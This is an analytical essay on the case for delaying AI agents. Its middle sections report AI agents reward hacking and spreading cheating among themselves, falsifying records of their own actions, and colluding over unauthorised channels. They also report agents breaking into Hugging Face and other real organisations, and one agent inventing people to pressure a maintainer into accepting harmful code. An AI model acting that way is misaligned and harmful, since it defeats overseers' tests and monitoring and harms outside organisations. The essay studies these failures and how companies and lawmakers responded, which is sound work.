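A company that delays alone leaves every rival free to add agency, so this kind of delay does the least to address the worry about a reckless one. The company's risk in waiting depends on how long it would take to catch up. If it could add agency in two weeks, it could rejoin the leaders soon after a rival moved, but if it needed nine months, it might lose its customers. Delaying alone is therefore least risky for the company when it could add agency quickly, which is also when the jump in capability would be most sudden.

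A national rule delaying agents would stop domestic rivals from adding agency first, provided that it covers internal use, but it wouldn't bind companies abroad. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, Axios reports. Then in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. The American lead is larger in some other fields, including cyber, where *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. A country would also have to decide what to do about open-weight models. Washington considered banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models reportedly exclude them so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on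 capability. On safety, it didn't*).

An international agreement comes closest to removing the excuse of a foreign rival, because it could bind the rival too. In 2024 scientists from several countries called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule would cover using agents to improve AI systems, which could make a short lead grow, though Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on whether such red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured more transparency.

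Enforcement would be difficult because a data centre training an agent looks much like one training a chat model. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Governments would have to accept similar inspections of their own military projects, where agents are very attractive and secrecy is normal. Even then, inspectors could miss a small group with a downloaded model and rented computers, although such a group would start months behind and could not pay for the largest training runs.

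## What warnings early agents give

If someone will eventually add agency to the models, it matters how much people already know about how agents fail. Supporters of gradual deployment expect people to learn this from early agents, through failures that do little damage. Several serious failures that came to light in the summer of 2026 show how well this works in practice.

### Four steps from failure to response

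A failure is useful as a warning only if it appears while agents are still too weak to do great harm, someone notices it and works out what caused it, and people with the power to change something then act.

A warning has no effect if any one of the four steps fails. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time. A single failure would then lead to a response 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41%. With five separate failures, the chance that at least one leads to a response would be 93%, so a series of small failures is much more likely to prompt a response than a single one. The 93% is too high, though, if an organisation that misses one failure tends to miss the next for the same reason.

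### Why the steps need to be small

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on a similar assumption of "approximate continuity". This means that AI's general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs rise fairly gradually. If developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very probably have overlooked some major problem. With smaller steps, they can test their safety methods on each new system, find the assumptions that no longer hold, and prepare only for the abilities they expect over the next few increases in scale.

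This assumption is about the size of the steps, and Shah and colleagues explicitly allow for progress that is very fast in calendar time. A developer adding agency after a delay could therefore try to satisfy it by alternating short rounds of training with tests. But people need time to notice a failure, investigate it and agree on a response. In the three-year example, agents' abilities rise six times as fast after a delay, so developers could test at the same number of stages but would have only a sixth of the time at each.

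### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research network. Most of them ran on an internal research model and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and was running them without many of the safeguards in its public products.

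Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and had already obtained the answers by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers, and they broke in mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

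Long before the incident, much weaker systems had engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI recalls an agent from a decade ago that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting targets and never finished the race. Cotra (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months before the incident, a typical publicly known case was a single agent altering a test or finding an answer file. Early agents had given warning of the cheating, but not of hundreds of agents organising themselves to cheat.

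The damage was limited, partly through luck. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers. According to Mollick's *Agency and Agents* (2026), many of the agents stopped at about the same time, perhaps because they had used up their budgets, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Noticed late and misread

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. The first message dates from 12 May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled the outage either did not know about the messages or did not understand what they meant. By 8 July, agents were communicating again.

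Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they linked them to the intrusion. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. It now calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

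The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they were not. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

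Britain's AISI had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in this case it gave the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

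| Who ran or commissioned the tests | Activity began | They recognised it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 May | 20 July | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

Developers took longer to understand these failures than to notice them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies because their tasks were hard. That explanation calls for changes in how developers train models, as well as stronger barriers around them. Anthropic's view shifted in the same direction. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but a month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and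 security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task.

Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had expected to find a few escaped agents stealing answers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models. Outsiders need the company's help to settle such doubts. The investigation at OpenAI concentrated on one week in July, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since argued that independent investigators should be able to search a model's training data for earlier incidents of the same kind (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges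 independent root cause investigations*).

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen. AISI decided that its testers must justify any internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

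All three organisations also concluded that impossible tasks are dangerous. The July tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, while Anthropic and AISI check beforehand that their test tasks can be solved. These are the organisations' own accounts, but it is encouraging that they found the same fault separately.

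The speed of the response is less encouraging. OpenAI's full report came on 26 August, 106 days after the agents' first message on 12 May. At tenfold growth a year, agents' time horizon doubles in about the same time. If agency arrived within three months of a delay ending, the whole jump would be over before a response this slow was ready.

### What politicians did

Some of Washington's responses were clearly reactions to the incident. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, complaining that it had apparently failed to detect the agents' activity in real time. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked both companies for more information in August, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) later called OpenAI's answer insufficient. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in response to OpenAI's own findings (Axios, *OpenAI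 faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). By October he was arguing that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls (The Next Web, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

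The link is looser for two House bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (2026). Two days is very little time to draft a bill, so the incident probably affected the bill's timing more than its content. Lawmakers had more time to draw on the incident for a September bill on security standards for agents, and Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, presents that bill as a follow-up to the breach.

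Other responses followed the incidents but had different causes. A Senate letter of 4 August was about the Trump administration's unpredictable oversight of new models (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Another, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), mentions the breach only because American models' refusals had left the victim relying on a Chinese model to investigate it. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety said the main motive for it was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. Politicians reacted quickly to the agents' failures with letters, inquiries and proposals, none of which restrains an agent by itself.

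### Cheating that spreads between agents

One cause OpenAI identified was that agents adopted goals from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an earlier warning, from 2025, that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals that no single member has. Finding out how this happens requires running groups of agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that cheated the test. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions.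 Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. They may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as taking it as permission, because it showed them code that passed the faulty test. Warnings worked better. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings.

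Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. In networks with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit did not always last.

Some of the cheating in teams came from the instructions rather than the group. A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, because the team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated 30 times out of 68 when given the same sentence. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because every problem had the same kind of fault and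 the experimenter planted the first cheat in most experiments.

In a 100-agent study at Google DeepMind, some agents cheated by using a flaw that the researchers had not planted. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that the agents began work on 71 open mathematics problems at 11:18. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and knowledge of it spread through a shared library. By 12:43 the group had "solved" all the remaining problems, although only 14% of the agents cheated (The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). Some agents objected. The agents also had a tool for sending complaints to the researchers, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

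A chat model has no teammates to copy, so testing one would not reveal these failures. An evaluator could paste a record of accepted cheats into a chat and watch how the model responds, but would first have to suspect that such records might affect its behavior.

### Testing agents or releasing them

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened in tests. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so customers could not have discovered its behaviour. They would probably have missed the problem in public releases of other models too. OpenAI found that its models can be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test when they run in the ordinary ChatGPT scaffold, with its standing instructions. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Customers run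 far more agents than testers do, so even a very rare failure could occur in public use, but probably nobody would read the record of it.

These cases are therefore more direct evidence for building and studying agents than for selling them. If a delay had banned only the sale of agents, all these tests could have gone ahead. A ban on developing agents would have prevented both the warnings and the attack on Hugging Face. Testing can harm outsiders, and anyone who proposes keeping agents in the laboratory has to take that harm into account.

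Release did help in one respect, by letting Vaid, who works at Harvard Business School, study groups of agents without a company's permission. A company could give researchers access without a general release, but it would then choose who gets it. Tests also can't replace what ordinary users learn from working with agents every day.

### Whether the lessons carry over

Critics of gradual deployment can object that people learn the wrong lessons from weak agents, and AISI's experience supports this objection. With earlier models, AISI had judged that the benefits of internet access in its tests were worth the risk, and by its own account it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Years of safe tests with weaker agents had made the practice seem safe for stronger ones.

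The evidence from experiments is also thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation. Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, and all of them tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly.

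A stronger agent might also hide its failures. In July the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and made little effort to hide this from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden it, and is not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

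One reply is that the cause of a failure can carry over to stronger models even if the particular failure does not. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked systems outside its test. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training. Flawed practice tasks are likely to remain a danger for stronger models, and developers can look for them without waiting for an attack. However, Anthropic does not think this cause explains everything.

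Stronger models may also behave better. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that an early failure can also lead people to overestimate the danger of later agents.

### Failures that people get used to

Small failures may also make people complacent. OpenAI's staff treated the outage of 4 July as a fault to repair, and the tests were running again within days. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

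The large failure had the opposite effect. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. OpenAI accepted delays to its most important research. But organisations that respond only to large failures lose the main advantage of starting with weak agents. They can partly fix this by deciding in advance which small failures must stop work. OpenAI now has such a rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

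## How people and institutions adapt to agents

Rules like OpenAI's cover what a developer does when its own agents fail. Most people affected by agents work elsewhere, and supporters of gradual deployment argue that it gives them time to adapt too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation because controlling which systems developers build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and because such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

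Bernardi and colleagues divide measures into those that avoid harmful uses, those that defend against them, and those that remedy the damage. Suppose criminals use agents to look for faults in online shops' payment systems. Prosecuting some of the criminals avoids some attacks by discouraging other criminals. Repairing the payment code is a defence, and refunding customers is a remedy.

### What people can do in advance

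Much of this work is possible before agents are in wide use:

| Adaptation | Possible beforehand | Needs working agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn when to trust an agent | Learning a subject well enough to spot a wrong answer | Learning which tasks agents get wrong and when to step in |
| Organisations change procedures | Keeping backups and limiting who can change important systems | Finding out which human checks still catch mistakes |
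| Defenders repair weaknesses | Fixing known faults and replacing old software | Finding faults that people have missed but agents can exploit |
| Lawmakers assign liability | Passing a general rule on who pays for damage | Applying the rule to actual cases |

Defenders can adapt before the public has agents, as long as agents exist, because a security team can search for faults with an agent that nobody else can buy. Users and courts depend more on ordinary use of agents to adapt.

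People seem to get much better results from agents when they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who knew which rules a script had to follow could count as an expert without having programmed. Novices got what they wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. People could acquire this kind of knowledge during a delay. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

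### Learning when to let an agent run

The most detailed evidence on what people learn from using agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper uses Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. Anthropic sees less of the agents that other companies build on its models, so it studied those through a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the calls by risk, autonomy and human involvement.

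Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models could work with significantly more autonomy than they do in practice, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

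The size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic mentions METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns against a direct comparison because METR measures how long tasks take a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a five-hour task takes it 75 minutes, less than twice the length of the longest Claude Code runs. Most turns are far shorter, but most of people's tasks may be short too. The longest runs also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and many people were returning from holiday projects to ordinary work.

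Users gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. Some of the rise in sessions without manual approval may have occurred because people who stay for 750 sessions were more trusting from the start.

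In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of a million. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none.

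The study covers one company's models over a few months. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and code is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones and suspects many of the riskiest actions were tests. It also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

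### Approval as a habit

Later figures suggest that some of this trust was fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but it could also mean that people have stopped reading them.

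Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the checker's results.

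People discovered this problem only once an agent was in real use. A company planning for agents in advance would probably have required human approval for every action and assumed that was enough. However, the experiment needed only paid testers and a working agent.

On 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new sessions on most of its plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. A deployment gap can therefore also close suddenly. Earlier users had gradually given their agents more freedom over hundreds of sessions, but the new default gave newcomers' agents much the same freedom from the first day.

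### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried to loosen supervision on purpose and in stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment, based on a questionnaire and a scan of the patient's face. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human review |
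|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a monthly sample of 10%, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The pilot tests autonomy more than agency, since the task is short and the main change between stages is how much a person checks the output.

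Small trials can miss rare harms. If each patient has probability p of serious harm, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no serious harm in 100 patients is therefore weak evidence against any rate below 3%, and in 500 patients, against any rate below 0.6%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a low-risk acne treatment, but not for an agent that controls bank accounts.

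An older Utah pilot shows how slowly supervision may loosen. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians checking every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one physician approved 97% of all recommended renewals. Nolla's target of 95% falls between these figures, so a system like Doctronic's could pass or fail depending on whether one physician's disagreement is enough to count against it. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

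About three months into the pilot, a status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits, most of which the state planned to measure later. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had learned of the pilot only after it began, asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which they could have done before the pilot began.

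Legal preparation began early. A Utah law clarified businesses' liability for AI and allowed supervised trials under relaxed rules, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the trials, dates from May 2024, more than a year and a half before Doctronic's pilot. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Doctronic has accepted liability for problems its system causes, according to Drug Topics (2026).

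Courts have not yet decided whether companies like these carry the responsibility that a doctor normally takes on by signing a prescription. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that this is "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Lawmakers can write a rule without waiting, as judges must, for somebody to sue.

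Trials like these would have trouble keeping up with a sudden jump. Nolla needs at least twelve weeks to reach its third stage, about as long as the whole jump took in the three-year example. If agents' time horizons grew tenfold a year, they would nearly quadruple in the seven months Doctronic spent in its first phase. The state can run several trials at once, and Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that it has added one for physical therapy after childbirth. But each trial needs physicians to review cases, and the number of physicians is limited.

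### On sale but little used

A deployment gap exists even where nobody restricts agents. Gallup, the polling company, asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The earlier figures below come from Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*:

| Use of AI at work | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | August |
|---|---|---|---|
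| Daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 50% | 52% | 53% |

The share of daily AI users grew by about a quarter between February and August. Agents' time horizons would have tripled in the same six months if they grew tenfold a year. The survey covers every kind of AI, and people use AI most often for writing, research and problem-solving, so the share who hand whole tasks to agents is probably much smaller.

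OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames how people use the tools. He said in Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or far too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation. Some people may use AI rarely because it does little for their job, or because checking its work takes as long as doing it themselves. Low use therefore doesn't measure the deployment gap, but the gap has been so persistent that selling agents is probably not enough to make society adapt.

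### What slow uptake can and can't soften

Slow adoption should soften some effects of a sudden jump in capability. If agents became eight times as capable within three months of a delay ending, most firms would still take years to reorganise their work around them. Wages and jobs would change more gradually than the agents did, and later adopters could learn from the first firms' mistakes.

However, uptake after a delay could be faster than the survey suggests. By then many people would be using strong chat models every day, and a company could add an agent to the same product in an update. Its customers would not have to find a new tool, learn to use it or persuade their employer to pay for it.

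Some harms also need very few users. One criminal group with a capable agent can attack thousands of organisations, most of which have never used an agent, and an AI company can use its agents for research as soon as they run. Slow uptake worsens security, because attackers can adopt agents at once while hospitals and small firms take years to adopt the same tools for defence. Slow uptake protects most against economic disruption and least against the misuse and runaway research that worry many supporters of a delay.

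### Dependence on agents

Critics of early release can argue that deployment creates dependence and commercial pressure faster than it creates safeguards. Some evidence for this comes from Claude Code. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that by June nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow some commands without asking. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, those using it complete about 25% more code changes. If auto mode is the cause, a firm that went back to approving every action would lose some of that output.

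Stopping a trial also becomes harder as it grows. Suspending Doctronic's pilot in April would have inconvenienced few people, but the state had little evidence that it should. If a serious problem emerges once many patients renew their prescriptions this way, the state will have stronger evidence, but suspending the service could interrupt their treatment. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts". The company hopes to add more drugs and has talked to regulators in Arizona.

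Despite this enthusiasm, Utah has so far kept physicians in charge of every renewal, and it can cancel the pilot. Commercial pressure can also produce safeguards. Anthropic built its automatic checker partly because customers disliked constant requests for permission, and in its own tests the checker was safer than the habit it replaced. A delay would not prevent dependence, because firms would come to rely on chat models instead, and some would be eager to buy agents as soon as they could. The objection is a good reason to set conditions before a product becomes popular, when they would disappoint fewer customers.

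### The months before a capability spreads

A new capability is usually available from only one or a few developers at first, and open-weight models catch up roughly four to seven months later. In that time, defenders with early access to the best agents can find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have equally good agents.

Four to seven months may be enough to fix known faults in important software, if the people who run it install the fixes. It is too short for most legislation or for a trial like Doctronic's. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, developing responses and carrying them out. A society that already has the staff and legal powers for this can get through more of the cycle before a capability spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build this resilience "uneven and largely untested".

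Delaying the sale of agents could give defenders a longer head start over attackers if developers let defenders use the agents in the meantime. Stopping development completely would give defenders more time to fix the flaws they already know about, but no agents to help find others. They could start searching with agents only after the delay ended, when attackers might be only a few months behind.

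## Weighing extra time now against lost time later

Researchers and lawmakers face the same tradeoff as defenders. A delay gives them longer to prepare while agents are weak, but it may leave them less time between the first strong agents and the first dangerous ones. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave rough estimates of both the time gained and the time lost.

### Christiano's estimate

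Christiano argued that the evaluation team that later became METR should publish more of what it learned about language-model agents. Some people feared that publishing would help developers build better agents. He answered that speeding up agents did less harm than it seemed, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration.

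Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano reasoned that if they were spending only millions on agents, many easy improvements had not yet been made, and companies would rush to make them once agents became profitable. Making some of them earlier would leave fewer to make during that rush. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

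He also thought an extra day once AI systems became risky would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. He expected that by then more people would be working on the risks, studying failures in the laboratory and using systems closer to the ones they feared. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was already far better than two a few years before, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

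Half a day worth twice as much exactly offsets the day lost, so Christiano was ambivalent based on timing alone. He leaned slightly towards faster progress on agents, partly because he considered agents built from scaffolds safer than larger models. But he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to make AI safer. AI companies were already looking for the same improvements, so one more person would change little. He also thought that faster AI progress in general had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3.

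### The calculation

Let r be the number of days gained later for each day of speeding up, and v the value of a later day relative to a day now. Speeding up by one day loses a day now and gains r later days worth v each, for a net value of rv − 1. Delaying by one day has the opposite effect, for a net value of 1 − rv.

| r | v | Speeding up by one day | Delaying by one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
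| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Christiano's range for r is therefore wide enough to support either side without any change in v.

A one-day delay also postpones the end point, the date by which people must finish preparing, by 1 − r days. Suppose people would have four years with weak agents and then four with strong ones without a delay. If r is 0.5, a two-year delay gives them six years with weak agents and three with strong ones, for a total of nine years instead of eight. At v = 2, both scenarios are worth 12 of the early years. At v = 3, the delay is worse, because it is worth 15 early years instead of 16.

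Whenever r is below 1, a delay leaves people with more time overall. It is harmful on grounds of timing only if v is greater than 1/r, which means above about 1.1 if r is 0.9, above 2 if r is 0.5 and above 5 if r is 0.2. If r is 0, no value of v is high enough. A comment on the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* describes the middle case, in which "powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened".

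Christiano pointed out that r must average zero across all forms of AI progress, because if everything in AI moved forward by one day, the end point would come one day sooner and nobody would get any time back. He expected r to be positive in neglected areas, where investment can still grow easily, and well below zero for computing hardware. If r were −0.5 for chips, slowing them by one day would postpone the end point by a day and a half. His argument is therefore not a general reason to oppose slowing AI, and it applies to agents only as long as they are neglected.

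### Three years of investment

Agents are no longer neglected. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI's newsletter about the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Much of that money pays for things other than agents, but spending on agents is clearly far above the millions in Christiano's example.

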